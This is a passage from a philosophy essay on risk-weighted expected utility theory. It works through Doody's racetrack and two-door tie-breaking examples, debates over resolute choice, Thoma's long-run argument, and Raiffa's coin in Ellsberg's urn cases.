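The function p² is convex, which means that its graph curves upwards, so each extra percentage point of probability adds more weight than the one before. Buchak calls an agent with a convex risk function risk-avoidant and one with a concave risk function, such as the square root, risk-inclined. As Briggs (2015), in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of Buchak's book of that name, points out, a 20% chance of a million dollars can count more than twice as much as a 10% chance. If r(p) = p² and the alternative is nothing, it counts four times as much. (Briggs attaches the words "convex" and "concave"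 to the opposite attitudes, which does not fit the formula.)

### Two reasons to dislike a gamble

Expected utility theory represents dislike of risk with a concave utility function, on which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two coffee drinkers to explain why Buchak also wants a risk function. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but would give up a guaranteed cup only for a chance at a very large gain. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two.

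Suppose the drinker with low tolerance values no cups at 0 and either one or two cups at 1. She maximises expected utility, so a coin flip between no cups and two is worth 0.5 to her. The other drinker values no cups, one cup and two cups at 0, 1 and 2, but weights a probability p of the better outcome by r(p) = p². The flip is worth 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 to her as well, so both drinkers prefer one cup for certain. Expected utility theory can explain the second drinker's preference only by wrongly supposing that she gets less from her second cup than from her first. Only the second drinker can value a coin flip between two equally ranked options below either option.

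A risk function can also explain the choices in Allais's example, which no utility function alone can. In a version with larger prizes, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and r(p) = p². The certain million is then worth 1, and the lottery is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. The 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, and the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121. REU fits both preferences because going from a 99% chance to certainty adds almost ten times as much weight as going from 10% to 11%.

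This calculation treats the prize money as the only thing at stake. Someone whose health and career are also uncertain has to apply REU to all her risks together, which can weaken or remove the effect of certainty.

Another argument for a risk function comes from a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone who maximises expected utility would refuse, however rich she was, a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $110. Rabin proved that she must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and winning any sum. An agent with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally also refuses the small bet, since −100 + (1/4 × 210) is negative. But she will risk $1,000 if she could win more than $3,000. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks Rabin's result is less troubling than it looks when applied to one person at one time. He might turn down the $110 bet, but he would take it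 if he had another $100,000, so the theorem's condition need not hold for him. The Allais preferences are the better reason to add a risk function, because they do not depend on what anyone would do at other levels of wealth.

### Two bets on one horse

In *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, Doody argues that REU has an unattractive consequence when options tie. He imagines a woman at a racetrack who thinks a horse called Easy Street has a one-in-four chance of winning. She can have a ticket for gamble f, a bet on the horse, or gamble g, a bet against it. The payoffs are in units of utility.

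| Gamble | Easy Street wins (1/4) | Easy Street loses (3/4) | Expected utility | REU when r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.125 |
| g | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.125 |

Gamble f guarantees her 2 and gives her a 1/4 chance of 2 more, so its REU is 2 + (1/16 × 2) = 2.125. Gamble g guarantees 1 and gives her a 3/4 chance of 2 more, so its REU is 1 + (9/16 × 2) = 2.125. The higher guarantee of f exactly offsets the better chance of a gain from g, so she is indifferent between the gambles.

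Suppose she decides to toss a fair coin, taking f on heads and g on tails. She then has a 1/8 chance of getting 1, a 3/8 chance of 2, a 3/8 chance of 3 and a 1/8 chance of 4. Her chances of getting at least 2, at least 3 and 4 are 7/8, 1/2 and 1/8. The REU of the coin flip is therefore:

1 + (7/8)² + (1/2)² + (1/8)² = 1 + 49/64 + 16/64 + 1/64 = 2.03125

This is 0.09375 less than the value of either bet. If one unit of utility is worth a dollar to her, she would pay up to about nine cents to take one of the bets instead of tossing the coin. Her sister shares her values and beliefs but maximises expected utility, so she values f, g and the coin flip at $2.50 each and would pay nothing to avoid the toss.

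### Where the loss comes from

We can find the loss by comparing each gain's weight in the coin flip with the average of its weights in f and g.

| Utility of at least | Chance under f | Chance under g | Chance under the coin flip | Average weight in f and g | Weight in the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 0.78125 | 0.765625 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
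| 4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.03125 | 0.015625 |

The last two columns add up to 2.125 and 2.03125. Tossing the coin averages the two bets' chances of each gain before she applies r. With a convex r, the weight of an average chance is lower than the average of the weights. Most of the loss comes from the chance of getting at least 3, where the two bets differ most.

The same thing happens with any convex risk function and any two options, A and B, when the coin selects A with probability λ and B otherwise.

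1. List every utility that either option can yield, from lowest to highest. For each level, let P be the probability that A yields at least that much, and let Q be the same probability for B.
2. If the coin is independent of everything else, the mixture yields at least that much with probability λP + (1 − λ)Q.
3. Because r is convex, r(λP + (1 − λ)Q) is at most λr(P) + (1 − λ)r(Q). This is the definition of convexity: a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below the curve.
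4. Multiply both sides by the gain in utility at that level, and add the results for all the levels. The REU of the mixture is at most λ times the REU of A plus (1 − λ) times the REU of B.
5. If A and B are tied, this limit is their shared value, so the mixture is never worth more than either.

REU is convex in the probabilities, so a mixture of unequal options is never worth more than the better one.

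When r(p) = p², the loss at each level is λ(1 − λ)(P − Q)² times the gain. The loss is therefore largest for a fair coin and shrinks as the coin becomes more biased. If the woman at the racetrack used a coin that selected f nine times out of ten, she would lose about 0.034 instead of 0.094.

With this risk function, the loss is zero only if the two options give the same chance of reaching every level of utility. This is true of all ties between certain outcomes, such as two identical cans of soup, and of many ties between gambles. If someone can bet on red or black at a fair roulette wheel for the same prize, she can toss a coin to pick the colour without loss, because she has the same chance of winning either way. But there is a loss if one option is certain and the other is not. By Doody's calculation, a coin flip between gamble g and a certain 2.125 is worth about 1.98, even less than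 the coin flip between f and g.

Being more cautious does not always make the loss larger. An extremely cautious agent might judge options only by their worst outcomes. Two options then tie when their worst outcomes are equally good. A coin flip between them has an equally good worst outcome, so the agent loses nothing by flipping. This agent's risk function gives no weight to any gain that is less than certain. The loss arises only if the function curves, and this one, although convex, is flat for every probability below 1.

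A concave risk function r reverses the inequality in step 3, so a coin flip between tied options is worth at least as much as either. For example, if r(p) = √p, getting 2 for certain ties with a 1/4 chance of getting 4 and otherwise nothing, because the gamble is worth 1/2 × 4 = 2. A coin flip between them has a 5/8 chance of yielding at least 2 and a 1/8 chance of yielding 4, so it is worth about 2.29. If r is convex in some places and concave in others, the coin flip can be better or worse than the tied options, depending on the probabilities involved.

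An agent who values coin flips in this way is easy to exploit. Suppose she will pay 0.2 for the toss. The toss leaves her with either the certain 2 or the gamble, each worth 2 to her, so she will pay another 0.2 to toss again. *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990) describes a general argument of this kind by the economist Jerry Green, who concluded that if people violate Independence, we should assume they dislike mixtures rather than like them. The argument assumes that the agent ignores her earlier tosses. If she takes them into account, she may be content with one.

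### Is the coin flip really riskier?

Doody thinks the racetrack example casts doubt on whether REU describes risk aversion at all. The coin flip has the same expected utility as f and g, so if a cautious agent values it less, it should be riskier, and he finds no good sense in which it is.

A common measure of risk is variance, the average squared distance of the outcomes from their mean. The variance of f is (1/4 × 1.5²) + (3/4 × 0.5²) = 0.75, and g and the coin flip have the same variance. The average distance without squaring is also 0.75 for all three. Counting bad surprises more heavily than good ones makes g riskier than f, because g's unlikely outcome is the bad one. It doesn't make the coin flip riskier than both, because the coin flip falls halfway between them.

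Buchak herself defines risk aversion using mean-preserving spreads, which move probability from the middle of a gamble towards its extremes while keeping the average the same. For example, a coin flip between 1 and 3 is a mean-preserving spread of a certain 2. On her definition, an agent is risk-averse if she never prefers the more spread-out gamble. But a spread always increases the variance, and Doody's three gambles have the same variance, so none is a spread of another.

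The coin flip has more possible outcomes than either bet, and a wider range of them, but Doody argues that neither feature in itself makes a gamble riskier. For example, a gamble with a 99% chance of paying $50 and a small chance of paying a cent more or less has three possible outcomes, but it is much safer than a coin flip between nothing and $100, which has only two.

A defender of REU can point out that Buchak's definition only covers pairs in which one gamble is a spread of the other. It leaves open how a risk-averse agent should rank other pairs. Agents that maximise expected utility don't rank those pairs by variance either. For example, if the payoffs of f and g were in dollars and an agent's utility for money were the square root of the amount, she would value f at about 1.56 and g at about 1.55. She would therefore prefer f, even though the two gambles have the same mean and variance.

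The best reply, though, is that Doody's measures could not have shown the coin flip to be riskier. Each averages some function of an outcome's distance from the mean. If two gambles have the same mean, the score of a coin flip between them must therefore be the average of their scores. Doody notices this for variance and says it is no coincidence. But to use these measures is to assume that tossing a coin between two equally risky gambles with the same mean adds no risk, which a defender of REU denies.

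Other reasonable measures do not assume this. One is Gini's mean difference, the average gap between the results of two independent runs of a gamble. It is 0.75 for f and for g but 0.9375 for the coin flip. When r(p) = p², the REU of any gamble is its expected utility minus half this average gap. That gives 2.5 − 0.375 = 2.125 for each bet and 2.5 − 0.46875 = 2.03125 for the coin flip.

With this risk function, REU is also the average of the worse result from two independent runs. If both runs use f, or both use g, the worse result averages 2.125. If the coin selects f for one run and g for the other, which happens half the time, the worse result averages only 1.9375. The coin flip is riskier in the sense that its outcomes differ more from one another, because the agent does not know which bet she will have.

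This answers the charge that REU does not track any real kind of risk, but it does not show that the agent is right to care about this kind. A different risk function also requires a different measure (with r(p) = p³, the relevant outcome is the worst of three runs), so a critic could complain that defenders can always find a measure to fit. The woman's preference at the racetrack also remains odd. She knows the coin toss will leave her with a ticket for f or a ticket for g, and she values each at 2.125, yet she would pay nine cents to avoid the toss and simply take one of them. Doody argues that this makes it unclear how she should value a future choice that she expects to settle arbitrarily.

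Doody points out that flipping a coin between the bets differs from the diversification investors use to reduce risk. Investors who diversify own part of each asset, whereas the coin flip gives her all of one bet and none of the other. If she could take half of each bet, she would get (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 if Easy Street wins and (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 if it loses. This state-wise average of f and g carries no risk, so she would value it at 2.5, more than either bet. She therefore objects only to leaving the choice between the bets to chance.

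The utility she loses by tossing the coin is proportional to the stakes. Armendt questions whether a rational agent must have the same risk function at every scale. He compares a gamble between gaining and losing 10 units of utility with one between gaining and losing a billion, where the loss is something like a slow death by torture, and asks whether it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second. If an agent's risk function could be nearly straight for small stakes and curved for large ones, she could lose almost no utility by tossing a coin over racetrack bets and still refuse to toss one over medical treatments. Buchak's theory rules this out because it gives each agent a single risk function.

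An agent who maximises expected utility can also have a reason to avoid coin flips if she has to prepare before she knows the result. Suppose a beach holiday and a skiing holiday are each worth 10 to her if she packs the right clothes and 6 if she does not. If she has to pack before the coin lands, choosing by coin flip is worth only 8. Crawford describes a general result of this kind by the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus. An observer who did not know about the packing might conclude that she had a convex risk function. The observer could test this by letting her toss the coin before she packs. She would then lose nothing by tossing it, whereas the woman at the racetrack dislikes the toss even though she has nothing to prepare.

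### Games in which nobody will toss the coin

A dislike of mixtures also causes problems in game theory, where players often need to be unpredictable. Suppose two players secretly choose heads or tails. The payer gives the matcher $2 if both choose heads, $1 if both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the matcher wants to match and the payer wants to differ. If both players maximise expected utility, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which both randomise and neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. Now suppose the matcher has r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. She is indifferent between heads and tails when the payer chooses heads about 41% of the time. Each choice is then worth about 0.34 to her, but tossing a fair coin is worth only 0.29, so she will not randomise. Crawford proved that games like this have no Nash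 equilibrium if the two prizes differ and at least one player strictly dislikes mixtures. If the prizes are equal, tossing fair coins is still an equilibrium, since neither player can then change the chances of any outcome. For games with no Nash equilibrium, Crawford proposed an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which each player is uncertain what the other will do but need not be uncertain about their own choice. He showed that one always exists in games with finitely many strategies, provided the players know the structure of the game and their preferences are continuous. The matcher can then pick heads or tails, as long as the payer does not know which.

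## Valuing a choice that will end in an arbitrary pick

The woman at the racetrack can avoid the disadvantage of a coin flip by taking one of the bets. But people often know in advance that they will face a tie, and have to decide whether to get into that position. For example, someone choosing between two restaurants may expect to like several dishes at the first one equally. To compare the restaurants, she needs to value a menu from which she will pick arbitrarily.

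An agent that maximises expected utility can easily value a choice that will end in an arbitrary pick. She can use the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, set out in Huttegger (2021), which values "X or Y" at the average of the values of X and Y, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them happens. If two dishes are each worth 10 to her, the average is 10 whatever the weights, so she doesn't need to know which one she will order. An agent with a convex risk function can't use this rule, because a lottery between two tied gambles can be worth less to her than either gamble.

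### Two doors

Doody puts the racetrack gambler in a hallway with two doors. Behind Door 1, she may take one of three prizes: a ticket for f (the bet on Easy Street), a ticket for g (the bet against), or 2.125 for certain. The only prize behind Door 2 is 2.0625 for certain. With r(p) = p², each prize behind Door 1 is worth exactly 2.125 to her.

She has no reason to expect to take any one of the three prizes over the others, so suppose she gives each a probability of one third. Opening Door 1 is then a lottery over all the prizes' possible payoffs.

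| Utility of at least | Chance | Weight | Gain over the previous level | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 11/12 | 121/144 | 1 | 121/144 |
| 2.125 | 8/12 | 64/144 | 0.125 | 8/144 |
| 3 | 4/12 | 16/144 | 0.875 | 14/144 |
| 4 | 1/12 | 1/144 | 1 | 1/144 |

The contributions add up to 2, so she should open Door 2 and take 2.0625, even though she prefers every prize behind Door 1 to that. She could have guaranteed herself more by opening Door 1 and taking the certain 2.125.

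This violates a principle that Doody calls Menu Superiority. Under this principle, an agent ought to prefer an action if she knows it will give her a menu on which she prefers every item to everything she could have otherwise. For example, if she likes every dish at one restaurant better than every dish at another, it would be irrational for her to prefer the second restaurant.

Her position looks even stranger if someone takes a cent off the certain sum and a cent off everything g might pay. Now f is the best prize, so she knows she will take it, and Door 1 is worth 2.125 again. If Door 1 were her only option, she would pay up to twelve cents to have the other two prizes made slightly worse.

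### Comparing the prizes in pairs

A uniform pick is only one way to settle on a prize. Doody also considers two procedures that deal with the prizes in pairs.

Under the process of elimination, she considers one prize and either takes it or rules it out. If she rules it out, she picks between the other two. Suppose she starts with f. Taking it is worth 2.125, while ruling it out means picking between g and the certain sum, which is like a coin flip worth about 1.98, so she takes f. For the same reason, if she starts with g or the certain sum, she takes that instead.

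Under the tournament method, she first compares two of the prizes, then compares the winner with the third, which has a bye. Suppose f has the bye. If g wins the first round, her pick between g and f will be worth 2.03125. If the certain sum wins, her pick between that and f will be worth 2.078125. She therefore chooses the certain sum in the first round, although she values it no more than g.

| Procedure | What she may end up with | Value to her | Better door |
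|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform pick | Any of the three | 2 | 2 |
| Elimination, starting with f | f | 2.125 | 1 |
| Elimination, starting with g | g | 2.125 | 1 |
| Elimination, starting with the certain sum | The certain sum | 2.125 | 1 |
| Tournament, f has the bye | f or the certain sum | 2.078125 | 1 |
| Tournament, the certain sum has the bye | f or the certain sum | 2.078125 | 1 |
| Tournament, g has the bye | f or g | 2.03125 | 2 |

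The agenda is the order in which she considers the prizes. Doody's second principle, Agenda Invariance, is that what it is rational to choose should not depend on the agenda. If it would be irrational to order the jellied eel when reading a menu from the top, it should be just as irrational when reading from the bottom. The gambler violates this principle, since the prize she should choose depends on where she starts. In the tournament she also prefers some agendas to others. Her sister, who maximises expected utility, values all these procedures equally when the prizes tie for her.

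Doody concludes that picking from this menu has no stable value for the gambler. There ought to be a single answer to which door she should open, but REU gives none unless we know how she will choose between options she ranks equally. He takes this as a reason to reject the theory.

### Does Door 1 have a value after all?

A defender could say that each procedure corresponds to a different decision tree, and that different trees are different problems, so it is no surprise that their values differ. Doody replies that the chooser faces one table with three prizes on it, not a series of real forks, and that the trees only represent ways of thinking about the prizes. This seems right. If she had to walk through a separate room for each comparison, the layout of the rooms might fix the value of Door 1, but here nothing outside her head fixes it.

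She could also look for a stable value by asking which procedure is best, since she is unsure which prize she will take because she is unsure which procedure she will use. The three versions of elimination are best, at 2.125 each, so she faces another three-way tie. If she settles that one by elimination, she faces yet another, which Doody sees as a regress.

The regress is easier to stop than Doody suggests. Under the process of elimination, the chooser always takes the first prize she considers, so she only has to know where she will start. If she always reads from left to right and the ticket for f is on the left, she can expect to take f. Doody argues that she should be unsure which agenda she will use because she is indifferent between them, but her reading habit is also evidence. She doesn't need to be certain, because Door 1 is as good as Door 2 if she has about a 75% chance of taking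 f and an equal chance of taking each of the others.

One might instead accept that nothing settles which door she should open. Doody could accept this if such cases were rare or outlandish, but he thinks anyone who is indifferent between risky gambles could face one. He may be overstating how often this happens, since her choice becomes predictable if the prizes differ by even a cent. But such cases are easy to construct deliberately, because every gamble ties with some certain sum.

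She may be wrong to give each prize a probability of one third if she has no idea what she will pick, but using a set of probabilities instead does not restore Menu Superiority. Doody mentions using a set but does not pursue it. If the set includes every way of dividing the probability between the three prizes, the value of Door 1 ranges from about 1.98, when she is equally likely to take g or the certain sum, to 2.125, when she is certain to take one particular prize. The value of Door 2 falls inside this range. Menu Superiority requires her to prefer Door 1, but she has no preference if she prefers a door only when it is better under every assignment of probabilities in the set, and she opens Door 2 if she goes by the worst case.

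The most promising answer is that she should not predict her pick, because she decides it. In the hallway, she can compare four complete plans. Three are to open Door 1 and take a particular one of the three prizes, and each is worth 2.125. The fourth is to open Door 2, which is worth 2.0625. She can pick any of the first three plans and carry it out.

Doody classes this answer as resolute choice, which means choosing the best plan and sticking to it even against one's later preferences. He thinks this is too great a drawback for a defender of REU. But the plan to open Door 1 and take f never requires her to act against her preferences. When she reaches the table she is indifferent between the prizes, so she only needs to use the plan she made in the hallway as a tie-breaking rule. If she can trust herself to do that, Door 1 is worth 2.125 and she should open it.

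### Swapping one tied option for another

An older argument shows why following a plan only when options tie is not always enough. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"*, argued that people who want to accommodate choices like Allais's should keep Independence and give up the assumption that an agent can rank all its options. His argument relies on the principle that if an agent is indifferent between two options at some point in a plan, replacing one with the other should not make an acceptable plan unacceptable.

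Suppose the gambler's racetrack prize depends on a fair coin toss. On heads, she gets g. On tails, she chooses between f and a certain 2.125. If she plans to take f, she faces a coin flip between f and g, worth 2.03125. If she plans to take the certain sum, she faces a coin flip between that sum and g, worth about 1.98. Before the toss, she prefers the first plan by nearly five cents, so only that plan is acceptable. But the plans differ only in what she takes on tails, and if the coin lands tails, she will be indifferent between f and the certain sum. Independence would rule out her preference for the first plan, because both plans combine a tied option with the same chance of g.

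So far, she can cope by planning to take f and using that plan to break the tie. Now suppose someone adds a cent to the certain sum, making it 2.135. After tails, she will prefer it to f. Before the toss, she knows that this will leave her with a prospect worth about 1.99 instead of 2.03, so she would pay up to four cents to have the extra cent removed. A small sweetener solves Doody's problem because the gambler then knows what she will pick, but the conflict in Seidenfeld's case remains. Seidenfeld's case is thus the more serious challenge to REU, even though it never exposes her to a sure loss, as Danan's money pump does. Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, therefore considers Seidenfeld's argument for people who deny that sure losses matter.

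A critic of Independence can object that the substitution principle assumes what Seidenfeld set out to prove. Seidenfeld offered a separate proof of the principle in a rejoinder to critics in the same journal issue. Rabinowicz (1995), in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, argued that the proof was invalid. Seidenfeld (2000), in *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, answered that the proof applies only to agents whose preferences are stable throughout. He used tie-breaking rules to argue that an agent who has preferences like the gambler's and reasons backwards from the last choice cannot remain indifferent between the two options at every choice point. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, replied by clarifying what it means for preferences to be stable.

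The gambler's preferences are stable in the sense that she ranks complete gambles the same way before and after the toss. She always ranks f and the certain sum equally on their own, and always prefers f when either would be the tails half of a coin flip with g. Her preferences would count as unstable only if stability required her ranking at the table to match her ranking of the two whole plans. That requirement is very close to Independence, so a critic of Independence has little reason to accept it.

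Rabinowicz's own proposal, which he calls wise choice, allows what is rational at a later stage to depend on what the agent did earlier or on what might have happened. After tails, the gambler could still count the chance she had of getting g, and so prefer f even to the sweetened sum. This removes the conflict, but it requires her to care about a ticket she can no longer get. Someone who didn't know about the coin toss would see her turn down 2.135 for a gamble she values at 2.125 on its own.

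### Foresight, plans and free information

Buchak discusses the general problem in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, replying to Briggs's objection that REU leads to bad sequences of choices. She distinguishes three ways of choosing over time. A naive chooser takes the first step of whatever plan now looks best, without asking whether she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer later and rules out plans she will abandon. A resolute chooser picks a plan and sticks to it. An agent that maximises expected utility makes the same choices in all three ways because, as Sarin and Wakker (1998) explain, she later chooses what she planned.

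They differ in the million-dollar version of Allais's example. With r(p) = p² and $5 million worth twice as much as $1 million, the agent values the certain million at 1 and the lottery at 0.9901. Before she decides, someone offers her a bonus worth 0.005 if she lets them tell her whether her ticket is one of the 89% that pay $1 million whichever option she chooses.

If she learns that her ticket is not one of the 89%, the lottery becomes a 10/11 chance of $5 million. This is worth about 1.65 to her, so she will prefer it to the certain million. What she does depends on how she chooses over time.

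| Way of choosing | What she does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Listens, planning to keep the million, then switches to the lottery if the ticket is not one of the 89% | 0.9951 |
| Sophisticated | Refuses to listen and takes the million | 1 |
| Resolute | Listens and takes the million whatever she hears | 1.005 |

Buchak agrees that the naive chooser is irrational, since she ends up with less than she could have had by ignoring the offer. The dispute is about the sophisticated chooser, who turns down free information and a bonus. Briggs argues that she is irrational too, because she would have preferred to listen and keep the million, and could have done so by taking each step when it came.

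Buchak replies that this depends on what an agent is. On one view, an agent is a series of selves, one for each moment, and each can only predict what the later ones will do. None of them can choose to listen and then keep the million, since the first self controls only the listening. Buchak compares this to a game in which two players each do the best they can, given what the other will do, and end up with a result that both like less than another possible result. We would usually call the players unlucky, not irrational. On the other view, an agent is a single person who lasts through time and can decide on a whole plan. Such an agent should be resolute and will get the bonus. Buchak does not choose between these views, but concedes that a defender of REU cannot combine sophisticated choice with the claim that standards of rationality apply to the agent over time.

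The first view, which likens the gambler's later self to another person, would also excuse her for opening Door 2. On this view, opening Door 1 lets somebody else pick her prize, and she has no idea which one she will get. But another person with no preference between the prizes would presumably give her the one she asked for. The comparison is more convincing in the Allais case, where the later self wants something different from what the earlier self wants.

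Buchak also has an answer to Doody's complaint that the value of a menu is unstable. Under REU, only final outcomes and complete gambles have fixed values. The amount a gamble contributes to a larger one depends on the rest of the larger gamble. Briggs had objected that this makes decisions hard to simplify. In Briggs's example, someone considers buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. Buchak points out that all the cursed outcomes are worse than all the others, so the buyer can work out separately what the cursed cases and the rest contribute. The buyer cannot do this for the cases with and without a topping, because their outcomes overlap in the ranking.

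This is a good defence in the frozen yogurt example, but it does not help with ties. If every outcome of one gamble is at least as good as every outcome of another, the two tie only if all the outcomes are equal. Tied gambles with different chances therefore always have overlapping ranges of outcomes, as f and g do, and the gambler has to consider everything behind Door 1 together.

### Buying and selling one bet

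Critics also use Dutch books against REU. These are sets of bets that lead an agent into a certain loss, or make it pass up a certain gain, when it judges each bet separately. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which Jacob has r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally. One bookmaker offers him a bet for 10 cents that pays $1 if an event with a probability of 0.3 occurs. A second bookmaker will then buy the same bet from him for 50 cents.

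Considered alone, the first bet is worth only 0.3² = 0.09 to Jacob, so 10 cents is too much to pay for it. Selling the bet exposes him to a 30% chance of losing $1, which is worth −1 + 0.7² = −0.51 to him, so he would want at least 51 cents. If he judges each offer separately, he turns both down. But if he accepted both, the bets would cancel out and he would keep 40 cents for certain.

Buchak answers that Jacob should judge the offers together. If he knows that both are coming, his best plan is to accept both, starting by buying the first bet. He will not have to force himself to follow through, because once he holds that bet, he will want to sell it for 50 cents. If he does not know about the second bookmaker, he may miss the 40 cents, but Buchak denies that this is irrational, because Jacob never sees a way to a certain gain and refuses it.

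This seems a fair answer to Joyce, since agents that maximise expected utility also have to consider what they will be offered later. But it leaves Jacob with no fixed price for a bet, so predicting what he will pay requires knowing what else he owns and expects. His foresight is enough here, but he would need to be resolute to get the sweetened million.

### Over the long run, the difference shrinks

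Resolute choice therefore looks like the best overall policy for an agent that uses REU. Doody calls this a Pyrrhic victory because of an argument in Thoma (2019), *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*. Thoma starts from a bet that the economist Paul Samuelson reported offering a colleague, a fair coin flip between winning $200 and losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Expected utility theory cannot easily explain both answers if the colleague would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the hundred bets.

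At first, REU seems to explain it well. Suppose the colleague values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p². Each bet wins $50 on average, and he values the bets as follows.

| Number of bets | Value of the series | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 100 | about $4,155 | about $41.55 |

Thoma gives the value of the hundred bets as $4,004.56, apparently from an approximation. The bettor refuses one or two bets but accepts any series of three or more. As the series gets longer, the value per bet approaches $50, its value to an agent that values every dollar equally and maximises expected utility.

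Thoma objects that life already consists of a long series of risky choices. When making a decision, an agent should consider anything that could change which option she prefers, and under REU her later gambles can change this. If she is resolute, she will choose a policy for all her gambles together. A policy of accepting small favourable bets does much better over a lifetime than a policy of refusing them, so she should accept the one in front of her. REU's recommendations are then nearly the same as those of expected utility theory, and REU no longer justifies the everyday caution it was supposed to explain.

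A defender could allow people to consider their gambles one at a time, or to be less than fully resolute. Thoma replies that what people should do would then depend on how they happened to group their choices. The risk function would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk, and we could infer little from it about what an agent will or should do.

The argument is strongest for small, independent gambles. Luck will not average out for someone who makes a single decision about dangerous surgery, or for someone whose gambles would mostly fail together because of one event, such as a recession. REU can still differ from expected utility theory in these cases, so Doody's claim that resolute choice removes REU's distinctive content is too strong.

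At the racetrack, though, the difference nearly disappears once the gambler counts the risks she already carries, even if she isn't resolute. Suppose the rest of her life adds an independent, bell-shaped uncertainty to her utility, with a standard deviation of 1, slightly larger than either bet's. The two bets still tie, but each now adds about 2.32 to her total, well above the certain 2.125. Tossing a coin between them costs her about a fifth of a cent instead of nine cents. She would open Door 1 and take either ticket, much as her sister would.

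## When a coin flip protects against unknown probabilities

A coin flip between two tied bets can be worth more than either bet to an agent that does not know the probabilities and dislikes not knowing them. The racetrack gambler dislikes tossing a coin between tied bets, but she knows how likely her horse is to win.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Besides the 90-ball urn, Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. The known urn has 50 of each colour, while the unknown urn could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet pays $100 if it matches the colour of the ball drawn. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that people typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the known urn.

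As with the 90-ball urn, no probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would each need a probability below one half in the unknown urn.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) held that many reasonable people neither want nor tend to follow the standard axioms in such cases. He reported that some of his colleagues followed the axioms, some cheerfully broke them, and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa was inclined to break them but felt guilty about it.

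Suppose the agent knows that the unknown urn holds at least 30 balls of each colour, so the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. Winning a bet is worth 100 units of utility to her, and losing is worth nothing.

### Raiffa's coin

Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989, ranks options by their lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities. If C is the set, and EUₚ(f) is the expected utility of option f when the chance of red is p, then:

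V(f) = the lowest value of EUₚ(f) for any p in C

Suppose an agent that follows this rule tosses a fair coin, then bets on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails.

| Chance of red | Bet on red | Bet on black | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Lowest value | 30 | 30 | 50 |

She wins if the ball is red and the coin lands heads, or if the ball is black and the coin lands tails. Her chance of winning is one half whichever color is drawn, so the number of red balls no longer matters. Raiffa used this in 1961 to criticize Ellsberg, arguing that there is no reason to prefer the known urn because anyone can get the same odds from the unknown urn by tossing a coin.

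The same reasoning works for any two options. Whatever the chance of red, the expected utility of the coin flip is the average of the two options' expected utilities. Neither can fall below that option's minimum, so the coin flip is worth at least the average of the two minimums. Under maxmin expected utility, a coin flip between tied options is therefore never worth less than either, but with a convex risk function it is never worth more than either.

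The coin flip is worth more only if the two options do badly in different circumstances. Tossing a coin between the bet on red and a certain 30 has no benefit, because the mixture is still worth only 30 if the chance of red is 0.3. Tossing between bets on unrelated matters does not help either. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, use the example of one bet on Athens being at least 20°C and another on Beijing being that warm. If each chance could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7 regardless of the other, both could be 0.3, so the coin flip is worth 30, the same as each bet.

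Raiffa also applied his argument to the 90-ball urn, where a third of the balls are red. Someone who prefers betting on "red" to "black", and on "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", as people usually do, should presumably prefer a coin flip between her two favourites to a coin flip between the other two bets. But both coin flips win half the time whichever ball is drawn, so Raiffa concluded that she must give up at least one of these preferences.

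A maxmin agent violates Independence. If the prize is worth 100, she values her two favourite bets at 33.3 and 66.7, and a coin flip between them at their average, 50. She values the other two bets at 0 and 33.3, but she also values a coin flip between them at 50, because each bet wins exactly when the other loses.

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, points out, as Ellsberg had, that the people in Ellsberg's example cannot use Raiffa's coin because the question fixes the colour and lets them choose only the urn. A maxmin agent that has to bet on red values the unknown urn at 30 and the known one at 50, so it prefers the known urn. If it may choose the colour, it can toss a coin to decide, and both urns are worth 50. It would pay up to 20 to be allowed to choose the colour, even though it does not care which colour it bets on. For the gambler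 in the hallway, by contrast, adding tied prizes behind Door 1 made that door worth less.

### Other ways to value an unknown chance

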